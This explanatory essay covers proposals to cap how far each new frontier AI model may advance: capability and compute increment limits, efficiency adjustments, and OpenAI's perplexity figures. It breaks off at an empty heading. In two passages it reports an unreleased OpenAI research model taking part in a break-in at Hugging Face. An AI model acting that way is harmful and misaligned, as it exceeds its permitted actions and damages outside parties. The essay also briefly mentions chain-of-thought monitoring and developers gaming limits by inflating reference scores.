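# Capability-Based and Compute-Based Limits on How Far Each New AI Model May Advance

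## What a limit on the step between AI models has to specify

An increment limit is a rule that lets a new AI model exceed an earlier model by no more than a stated amount on a stated measure. The idea comes from a debate about how to slow, or "pace", the development of frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build these models. Under such a limit, developers could keep improving their models, but in smaller steps. Whether a step is small depends on the measure. A rule could limit the computation used in training, how accurately the trained model predicts text, or the tasks it can complete.

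### How developers build and measure a model

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This process produces abilities that nobody designed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay from November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains in deliberately simple terms that a developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, and then draws out the model's latent abilities.

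Much of that drawing out happens in post-training. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Pachocki concedes that newer methods can blur the line between the training phases, which matters for any rule that counts only one phase.

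Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. A "reasoning" model uses more of it by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and a user can also use more by having a model try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. The same model can therefore perform better or worse depending on how much compute someone uses to run it.

Developers count training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A training run of 10^26 FLOP involves a hundred trillion trillion of them. (FLOP is an amount of work. FLOP per second is the speed of a chip.)

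A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for example several hundred software bugs to fix, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Once the best models solve nearly every task, the score no longer separates them. Pachocki notes that by the time of GPT-4, this had largely happened to the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Researchers partly address this by combining many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model a single number.

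### The definition, and two rules that resemble it

Let m(x) be the score of model x on a measure where higher means more capable. The difference form of an increment limit is

m(new) − m(reference) ≤ d

where the reference model is the earlier model that serves as the point of comparison, and d is the permitted step. On a measure where lower is better, such as average prediction error, the two terms swap places. For quantities that grow by multiplication, such as training compute, the ratio form is more natural:

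c(new) / c(reference) ≤ r

Taking logarithms turns the ratio form into a difference, log c(new) − log c(reference) ≤ log r, so the two forms have the same structure. They are not interchangeable for every measure, because a ratio makes sense only on a scale with a true zero. Training compute has one, since zero FLOP means no training, but the makers of a capability index usually choose where its zero falls. If two models score 50 and 60 and the makers add 100 points to every score, the ratio falls from 1.2 to about 1.07 while the difference stays at 10, even though the models have not changed.

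An increment limit sets no end point, unlike a fixed ceiling, and no time period, unlike a rate limit. A generation is whatever the rule counts as one step. If each generation may raise a capability score by d, the permitted score after n generations is the starting score plus n × d. If each may multiply compute by r, the permitted compute is the starting compute times r to the power n. With r = 3, five generations allow 243 times the original compute.

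| Rule | Condition | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | m(new) ≤ X | The size and speed of every step below X |
| Rate limit | The best score rises by at most a per year | The size of a single step, up to the year's whole allowance |
| Increment limit | m(new) − m(reference) ≤ d | The number of steps in a year, and the level they finally reach |

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would set a fixed ceiling by outlawing "superintelligent" AI. Forethought's research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) gives the fullest sketch of a rate limit. It proposes "speed limits", under which a developer works out how fast it could advance while staying safe under its current procedures, and commits to go no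 faster. The note also gives a worked example of a trigger for a pause. Suppose a company's better algorithms used to halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. If the company achieves an eightfold reduction within 18 months, it has made three years of progress in half the time, and if AI is plausibly the cause, it should pause unless strong protections are in place. Forethought chose a span of three years' progress so that a single lucky period would be less likely to activate the trigger. The trigger would apply equally whether the eightfold gain came in one model or was spread over ten.

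A minimum wait between generations turns a limit of d per step into a rate limit of d per waiting period. Without a wait, a developer with heavily automated research could take many permitted steps in quick succession.

Some proposals set a series of ceilings, each of which lifts once developers meet a safety condition. Unlike an increment limit, a ceiling lets a developer far below it jump all the way to it in one model, while a developer just under it can hardly advance. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, worries about "overhangs", in which restraint lets potential progress build up and then reach a society that has not adapted to it. Lifting a ceiling could release that progress in a single model, whereas an increment limit would spread it over several.

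### The choices a drafter has to make

Anyone who writes an increment limit has to settle six things, and a gap in any one of them can undo the rest.

- The measure. If the rule limits what a model can do, it must also fix the conditions of the test, since prompts, tools and inference compute all move the score.
- The reference model, which may be the developer's own last model or the best model anywhere.
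- The size of the step, d or r. The measure's precision sets a lower bound here: if two tests of the same model differ by three points, nobody can enforce a limit of two.
- What counts as a generation. If only a new pretraining run counts, a long course of post-training escapes the rule. If every small update counts and becomes the next reference, a developer can add up to d with each update and never break the limit.
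- When someone judges compliance. The moment could be the start of training, its end, the first use inside the company, or public release.
- What happens on a breach. Before training, an authority can refuse permission. Afterwards the model exists, and the remedies are cruder. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports what OpenAI did with an unreleased research model that had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models: it deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access.

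The last item should also cover exceptions. Forethought would let a company exceed its speed limit if compliance would make it fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, or adopt a new policy with a higher limit. Both clauses are understandable, but in a race where each company regards the others as less cautious, the first could leave the limit with little effect. Preventing that would depend heavily on how strictly "demonstrably" is interpreted.

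### Which earlier model to compare with

The choice of reference model can by itself decide whether a new model is within the limit. In a hypothetical example, the limit is 5 points on a capability index. Company A has the leading model, which scores 150. Company B last released a model that scores 138, has since trained one that scores 143 and keeps it for internal use, and now wants to release one that scores 147.

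| Reference model | Its score | Step to B's new model | Result under a limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's last released model | 138 | 9 | Fails |
| B's last trained model | 143 | 4 | Passes |
| The best model anywhere (A's) | 150 | −3 | Passes |

The option in the middle row is also a loophole, because B can train an intermediate model at 143, barely study it, and go straight on to 147. Splitting a jump in two improves safety only if something like testing or outside review is required between the two steps.

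The two main options also affect competition differently. If each company must measure from its own last model, the frontier moves only when the leader moves, and companies that release at the same pace stay the same distance apart. Followers will dislike this because it freezes the ranking, and a newcomer has no earlier model to measure from. If everyone measures from the best model anywhere, followers may catch up in one step and then overtake. Under a limit of 5 points, B could release at 155, A at 160 and B at 165, so that each company soon moves 10 points at a time. With more companies taking turns, each company's steps grow even larger.

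Which version is safer depends on whose preparation matters. Staff who have worked only with a model at 138 will find much that is new at 147, even if another company's customers have used something stronger for months. For outside defenders, such as a bank that must withstand AI-assisted hacking, the best model anywhere is the one that matters. A company can apply the own-model version without knowing anything about its competitors, but the best-model version requires knowing what rivals have not released. In July 2026, by Nolan's account, OpenAI had an internal system more capable than the model it had just released.

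### What small steps are for, and four tests of a measure

Advocates of restraint want safety work to keep up with AI development. Carlsmith argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure that the next stage's systems will not be catastrophic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use it well, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. An increment limit also bounds how surprising each new model can be, which delay alone does not do. Pachocki expects further pretraining progress to bring new transformative abilities, and admits that he does not know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them today. Forethought argues that when development moves faster,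 developers have less time to explore a new model and are more likely to miss risks they were not looking for, and outside reviewers and whistleblowers have less time to act.

If that is the purpose, a measure can fail it in four ways, and each gives a test.

The measure has to track risk. A limit of 5 points prevents large surprises only if a 5-point gain never conceals a very large change in what a model could do if misused or out of control. The measure also has to reflect added danger from any source, whether pretraining, post-training or heavier use of inference compute. Forethought lists persuasion, hacking, strategy, coordination and research among the fields where AI far beyond human experts would be most dangerous, and a single score may rise smoothly while ability in one of these fields jumps.

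Developers may not know the value in advance, because they often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A limit that can be checked only at release comes late, because a model can do harm while it is still inside the company that trained it. OpenAI said it had never intended to release the research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

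Whether outsiders can check a limit depends heavily on what it measures. Forethought points out that rivals can roughly observe a company's stock of computing hardware, but that progress through better algorithms is hard to measure from outside. Experts told Nolan that companies want neutral verification because no single company can credibly slow down alone, since it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman complain that they make consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers work to comparable standards.

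A developer may try to game an increment limit. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a mandatory risk report that a determined company would find difficult to game. A number leaves less room for interpretation than a report, but an increment limit depends on two numbers, and a developer can manipulate either. It can make the new model look weaker, or it can make the reference model look stronger, for instance by retesting it with better tools and a larger inference budget, so that the limit allows a more capable successor.

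### Proposals and commitments in late 2026

Some of the people now asking for limits would have to obey them. More than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier", the statement that Nolan reported. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

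More specific proposals followed in November. Pachocki called for successive limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but gave neither a first value nor a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Altman and Brockman then called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they did not say who would verify compliance or what would follow a breach. Amodei (2026) made pacing one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps and names no values. All three proposals are closer to a series of ceilings than to an increment limit.

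The commitments companies have made concern timing and procedure. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The company is also trying out a 14-day period after training in which it will not use a frontier-advancing model to research how to make the next generation more capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes Altman's statement that, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, developers agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety. As their proponents and the press describe them, none of these proposals or commitments sets a maximum step from one generation to the next, and the coverage mentions no law or signed agreement that does. A less prominent statute or contract might contain such a cap, but the participants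 in this debate do not cite one.

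## Capping the growth of training compute

Lawmakers already sort AI models by training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 in 2023, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both thresholds are fixed, whereas a cap on growth would use the ratio form of the increment limit, c(new) / c(reference) ≤ r. Developers and regulators would therefore have to count c in the same way.

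### Counting the operations

Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations. The formula fits a dense model, which uses every weight to process every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token, and for these N is the number of weights used per token.

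DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese reasoning model, has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A comment under *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the same figure rounded to 3 × 10^24. A dense model with 37 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text would need the same compute.

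An inspector can also estimate a training run's compute from its hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, the DeepSeek run would need about 17,600 chips for a week, or 1,760 for ten weeks. Chips in real training runs fall well short of their rated speed, so the true number would be higher. Inspectors can still use the two methods to check each other.

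### What belongs in the count

Pistillo and co-authors point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run, but Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, adds up the compute used for pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

Heim and Koessler prefer to count only pretraining compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pretraining, and that recounting compute for every fine-tuned version would burden a great many companies. They also consider fine-tuning compute too small to matter, at around 1 percent of pretraining compute in most cases and 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of.

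The last of these arguments is weaker now. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports that around September 2024 developers of reasoning models learned how to gain at least as much from tripling post-training compute as from tripling pretraining compute. It cites one estimate that developers can expand this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. A cap that ignored reinforcement learning would move the growth there. Much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model to produce attempts, so the cap would also have to count those operations as training, even though the same operations count as inference when a customer pays for them.

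| Item | Problem if the cap leaves it out | Problem if the cap counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | Developers shift their spending to it | Each update needs a new count |
| Synthetic data | A developer trains a large model to write text for a small one and declares only the small one | Someone has to decide how much of the large model's training to add |
| Failed runs | A developer can label useful work a failure | An accident uses up part of the allowance |
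| Experiments | Developers can search for better methods without limit | The cap now limits a research programme instead of a model |

Experiments are by far the largest omission. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A cap on a company's total research compute would cover them, but that is a different kind of rule. A limit on the model itself could defensibly count every operation that shaped the final weights, either directly or by generating training data with another model. This would exclude failed runs and experiments, even though what developers learn from them makes the next run more productive.

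### The 0.2 OOMs/year target

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 forum post, is the best-known proposal for a cap on compute growth. It proposed that humanity keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the largest permitted run would grow by about 58 percent a year, doubling every 18 months and increasing a hundredfold every decade. The trend at the time was about 0.5 OOMs, or a factor of 3.2, a year.

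The post anchors the path at 10^24 FLOP in 2022. For any year Y, the ceiling F is

log₁₀ F(Y) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

This is a rate limit, but if each developer trained one generation a year and measured from its own previous model, the same number would give an increment limit with r = 1.58.

The author modelled the target on the 2°C goal in climate policy, which gave governments and campaigners one measurable aim before they had agreed on how to reach it. For the same reason, the author does not insist on a single justification, since people with different worries could support the same number. The post does argue on economic grounds that society needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock on the scale of ChatGPT, so faster growth would bring little benefit. The path is anchored to an early date because, if it began on the day of the negotiation, anyone who wanted a looser limit would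 gain by delaying the talks.

That anchor made the proposal far stricter than its growth rate suggests. The author estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which the formula would not permit until March 2029. The largest training runs have since probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The formula would not permit runs of that size until 2032.

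One commenter objected that a ceiling below GPT-4 would make every developer except OpenAI second-class until 2029. An increment limit is measured from whatever model exists when the rule takes effect, rather than from a fixed level, so it also leaves in place all the growth before that date.

Another commenter worried about a compute overhang, a growing stock of chips that could support a much larger training run than the rule allows. If the limit rose more slowly than hardware improved, someone could quickly get far ahead by ordinary means. The proposed limit would double every 18 months, slightly faster than the two-year doubling of transistors on a chip described by Moore's law. This partly addresses the worry, but it does not account for chips that companies add by spending more.

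### Why regulate compute at all

A developer can know how much compute a training run will use before it begins, which gives compute limits an advantage over tests of a finished model. Heim and Koessler explain that a company can calculate the figure from the model's design and the planned amount of data, and has good reason to do so carefully, since they estimate that the chip time for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about 70 million dollars even on optimistic assumptions about rental prices. An authority could therefore refuse permission before the run starts. Reinforcement learning is harder to plan because a developer may want to continue for as long as scores rise, but the developer can keep a running total of the compute used and stop at the limit.

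Compute can also be counted, and unlike a benchmark, it remains a usable measure as models improve. Heim and Koessler consider the exact counting method unimportant because the compute used in leading training runs grows about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a threshold that models pass by a wide margin, but not for a tight limit on the ratio of a new model's compute to its predecessor's. If a developer counts every operation for its old model but omits a quarter of them for the new one, it would report a 2.1-fold increase as 1.58-fold.

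Large training runs also leave traces in hardware. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of the thresholds in the AI publication Transformer, argues that secret frontier training is very unlikely, since a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of being discovered. However, chip records alone do not show which operations went into which model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that as algorithms improve, smaller clusters can produce the same capability, so inspectors have to monitor more of the world's compute.

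Training compute is measured in the same unit, FLOP, for every developer, but equal growth ratios do not mean equal progress. A developer whose last run was wasteful can improve a great deal by copying its rivals' methods, without using any more compute.

The case for capping training compute depends on compute being related to what models can do. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular patterns in which a model's prediction error falls as its training compute rises, and lower error tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk. Each link is imperfect, and they call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

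### From a filter to a cap

Heim and Koessler can accept a crude proxy because they use a compute threshold only as an initial filter, to pick out models for notification, testing and risk assessment. The results determine what precautions the developer must take. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats the threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny. Transformer's defence depends on the same two stages, with regulators testing every model above the threshold and restricting only those that prove dangerous. Transformer argues that without a filter, every start-up would have to pay for tests that only the largest companies can afford.

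Mistakes in a filter do fairly little harm. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to run some unnecessary tests. A cap has no second stage to correct the error, so it forbids the harmless model and permits a dangerous one whose developer found a way to use less compute. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less definitive requirements, and a prohibition is about as definitive as a requirement can be. Most of their defence therefore does not apply to a cap, although the practical advantages of compute do.

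A provisional cap fits their argument better, because they would allow compute-based precautions if regulators can lift them once they prove unnecessary. Under such a cap, a developer that wanted to take a larger step than r would first have to show through tests that the step was safe.

The two uses also require different kinds of correlation between compute and capability. A compute filter only has to separate the few largest models from the thousands of small ones, which differ in compute by factors of hundreds or more. An increment limit compares successive models, so it requires a doubling of compute to produce roughly the same gain in capability from one generation to the next. When models are that close in compute, other influences on capability can easily outweigh it.

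Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that compute thresholds will last even as a filter. He argues that nearly every major AI law in force or in draft assumes that larger pretraining runs drive progress. He expected the supply of text to become a constraint, and saw developers turning to reasoning methods that a pretraining threshold does not capture. Transformer suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning as well, and perhaps even for inference. Caputo's forecast is still in dispute, since OpenAI's chief scientist expects further progress from pretraining. His legal point does not depend on the forecast, because if capability can grow substantially by another route, a limit on pretraining compute leaves that route open.

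### Progress without additional compute

The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compared models' training compute with one measure of capability, the length of task they could complete. It found an R² of 0.73, which means that compute accounted for about 73 percent of the variation in task length. Release date accounted for even more, as one would expect if better algorithms and data let developers get more out of each operation every year.

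Researchers express this improvement as a yearly factor. If a developer needs only a third of last year's compute to reach the same performance, efficiency has tripled. The standard estimate of about 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of models from 2012 to 2023. Its starting point is a scaling law in which prediction error depends on the number of parameters and the amount of training data:

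L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. The researchers replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially over time, then calculated how fast these had to grow to fit the published results. The method covers only pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this result with a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive and an estimate of around 3x a year based on falling prices.

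Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6 times. They first combined results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, then related that score C to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k shows how much capability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, where the training method stayed the same, isolates k and gives an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This estimate depends heavily on k, since the slope from the Llama 2 models gives a factor of 4 and the slope from the Llama 3.1 models gives 20. The full range runs from 1 to 50.

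Their equation also gives a rough estimate of how a compute cap would affect progress. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on this scale, and would have gained 0.30 of those points even with compute frozen. Doubling compute each year would add 0.168 × ln 2, or 0.12 points, for a total of about 0.41, which is three-quarters of the historical pace. If compute instead grew by a factor of 1.58 a year, the target from 2023, capability would still improve at about two-thirds of the historical pace. All the uncertainty in k carries over to these figures, and they hold only if a cap would not slow the search for better methods.

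The highest estimates concern catch-up progress, meaning how quickly later developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute used to reach each of a series of capability levels on a published index between 2023 and 2025. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.) The median trend was a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average was close to 60-fold. Results for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. A commenter on the full post took that spread as evidence that the method is unreliable and added that developers increasingly tune later models to do well on benchmarks, but agreed that 3-fold a year is too low for catch-up progress. The author's overall estimate was 20-fold a year,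 with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

Followers can progress faster than the frontier because they can train on the outputs of stronger models. The rate of efficiency gain that matters for an increment limit therefore depends on the developer. The leader can use only frontier efficiency gains, while a follower whose increment is measured from its own last model may benefit from the much larger catch-up gains.

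### What a doubling permits

Suppose each developer trains one generation a year and may use at most twice the FLOP of the last. If efficiency triples in the same year, the new model performs as though its developer had used 2 × 3 = 6 times the compute with the old methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same multiplication to the whole industry. With compute growing about 4.5 times a year and pretraining efficiency about 3 times, efficiency-adjusted compute rises more than tenfold a year. Including an informal estimate of post-training gains raises that to more than thirtyfold.

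| Efficiency gain in a year | Adjusted step under a cap of 2 | Cap on FLOP that would hold the adjusted step at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 times | 0.67 |
| 6 times | 12 times | 0.33 |
| 16 times | 32 times | 0.13 |
| 60 times | 120 times | 0.03 |

The right-hand column shows that the problem is hard to solve by choosing a stricter r. Even a complete freeze, with r = 1, permits an adjusted step as large as the efficiency gain. To hold the step at 2, each training run would have to use less compute than the one before.

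A compute cap may achieve more than the table suggests, because some improvements pay off mainly at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured efficiency gain comes from using such designs at ever larger scale, slower growth in compute would also slow gains in efficiency. But these runs were tiny by current standards, and the conclusions for large models are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The Epoch AI essay also notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and it gives better data as the more likely explanation.

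### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's models provide the clearest counterexample. Each earlier GPT generation used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had not published the figures.

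Epoch AI illustrates the reason with round numbers. Instead of spending 200 million dollars on pretraining and 2 million on post-training, a developer with the new reasoning techniques could reach the same performance with 20 million and 2 million. OpenAI had not yet learned to apply those techniques at GPT-4.5's scale and faced pressure from competitors, so it applied them to a smaller model.

With GPT-4.5 as the reference model, GPT-5 would have met any cap on the growth of training compute, including a freeze. Yet GPT-5 scores 0.56 points higher than GPT-4.5 in Ho and colleagues' data, about as much as the frontier gained in an average year. Part of that difference comes from GPT-5's longer reasoning during use. The size of the gain also depends on the reference model, since GPT-5 scores only 0.14 points higher than o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released before it.

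GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Epoch AI estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. A cap of 0.2 OOMs a year, starting from GPT-4 instead of 2022, would have allowed about 3.2 times by the end of that period. Its author regarded that growth rate as a drastic slowdown, but the cap would have permitted most of the leading models of mid-2025. Over the same period, the best capability score rose from 1.60 to 2.65.

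Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary. Once post-training takes up a large share of a model's training compute, developers can no longer multiply it without also increasing total compute substantially. A cap would then have more effect, until someone found another method that needs less compute.

### Adjusting the cap for efficiency

The cap could instead apply to efficiency-adjusted compute, and the 2023 proposal already contained a version of this. Its suggested measure, the "effective training footprint", adds the compute of a base model to that of any later training, sums the footprints of models that a developer combines, and multiplies the result by the savings from any major algorithmic innovation. The multiplication makes the cap much stricter. If efficiency triples each year and every gain counts as major, a footprint that may grow by a factor of 1.58 leaves room for only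 0.53 times as much actual computation, so the permitted training runs would shrink by almost half each year.

Nobody knows the efficiency factor well enough to write it into a rule. Epoch AI's essay offers a guess of a tenfold gain per year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, and stresses that the evidence is weak. A regulator who accepted the guess and wanted an adjusted step of 2 would cap training FLOP at 0.2 times the previous model's. If the true gain were 2, the rule would force developers to build models weaker than their last ones. If it were 50, they could take an adjusted step of 10.

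Estimating the factor separately for each new model would be more accurate, but it would lose many of the advantages of using compute. A cloud provider's records would no longer be enough, because the regulator would also need to see the training method, which companies guard closely. No one could be sure of the factor before training, either. A developer can try a new method in small runs, but those will understate any advantage that grows with scale, as the transformer's advantage did. Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute tracks risk better than raw compute, but reject it as a first filter because it is much harder to measure.

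A commenter on the 2023 proposal suggested limiting raw compute and adjusting the limit according to a basket of benchmarks, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation. This would correct the cap only after each generation, so the first model to use a major new method would escape the adjustment. It would also give developers a reason to keep their benchmark scores low, because the amount of compute they were allowed would depend on those scores.

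## Pretraining loss as the measure of the step

A compute cap needs an efficiency factor because the same number of operations produces a better model each year. A regulator could avoid estimating that factor by measuring how well the trained model predicts text. Better algorithms, better data and more chips all reduce the prediction error, so a limit on how far the error may fall would cover all three.

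### Log-perplexity

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty for each token of a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. Log-perplexity is the average penalty over a text of n tokens:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

Here xₖ is the k-th token, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given all the tokens before it. L, also called the cross-entropy loss, is the quantity that pretraining reduces and scaling laws predict. Perplexity is e^L.

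Suppose the text is a line of code, "return total;", and the model sees it as three tokens.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Penalty, −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| return | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| total | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| ; | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The penalties add up to 2.30, so L is 2.30 / 3, or 0.77. The perplexity is about 2.15, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between roughly two equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "total" a probability of 0.50 would have a log-perplexity of 0.54.

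Developers calculate L on text held out of training, because a model can memorise text it has seen. A lower loss is better, so an increment limit takes the form L(reference) − L(new) ≤ d.

### OpenAI's figures

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that developers usually treat their pretraining losses as trade secrets. OpenAI published some of its own in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates to 22 November 2026. OpenAI measured these losses on a fixed snapshot of its internal code. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on these numbers most, though he concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on.

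| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | over 45% | Later models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | A model he does not name | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
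| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Future models | More transformative abilities, of unknown kinds |

The second column is the geometric mean, e^(−L), assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is standard. The model behind the first ChatGPT and one that solves research problems in mathematics differ by about ten percentage points, so a limit on the step would have to rely on very small differences.

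Pachocki wants developers to commit to a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One example he gives is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. A further limit would follow once the milestone was reached, but he gives no value for either limit.

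### The case for measuring loss

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, but Pachocki expects loss to stay informative. Developers can use the same held-out text for many generations of models, because even a very good model makes errors in predicting it.

Loss also reflects efficiency gains that a count of FLOP misses. Microsoft says it pretrained its new base model 4 to 12 times more efficiently per FLOP than DeepSeek pretrained V4 Pro Base, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*. If so, the two companies could use the same amount of compute and end up with very different losses. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, made a similar point in a personal capacity, in comments quoted by thezvi. The employee doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric for pacing but considers it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration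 seems to come from efficiency.

A developer can also calculate loss throughout pretraining and stop at the limit, whereas many tests of ability only make sense after post-training. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft had finished pretraining its model, which took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia chips, but not post-training. At that stage the company could measure the model's loss but could not yet test the finished product.

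Pachocki also favors measuring steps by loss because AI systems could help to build their successors. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when it switched to the model at 0.76, and solutions then began to arrive one after another. He thinks pretraining research could see a similar rush of results as soon as 2027. A limit on loss would restrict the size of each step whether people or AI systems found the improvements.

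Using pretraining loss to measure the step assumes that lower loss brings greater ability. Thezvi accepts that the two are correlated but questions how strongly, since nearly everything about these models improves over time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss values. Even if the correlation is strong, a safety team that knew the next model would have a loss of 0.71 would not know which abilities to test for.

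### Comparing one company with another

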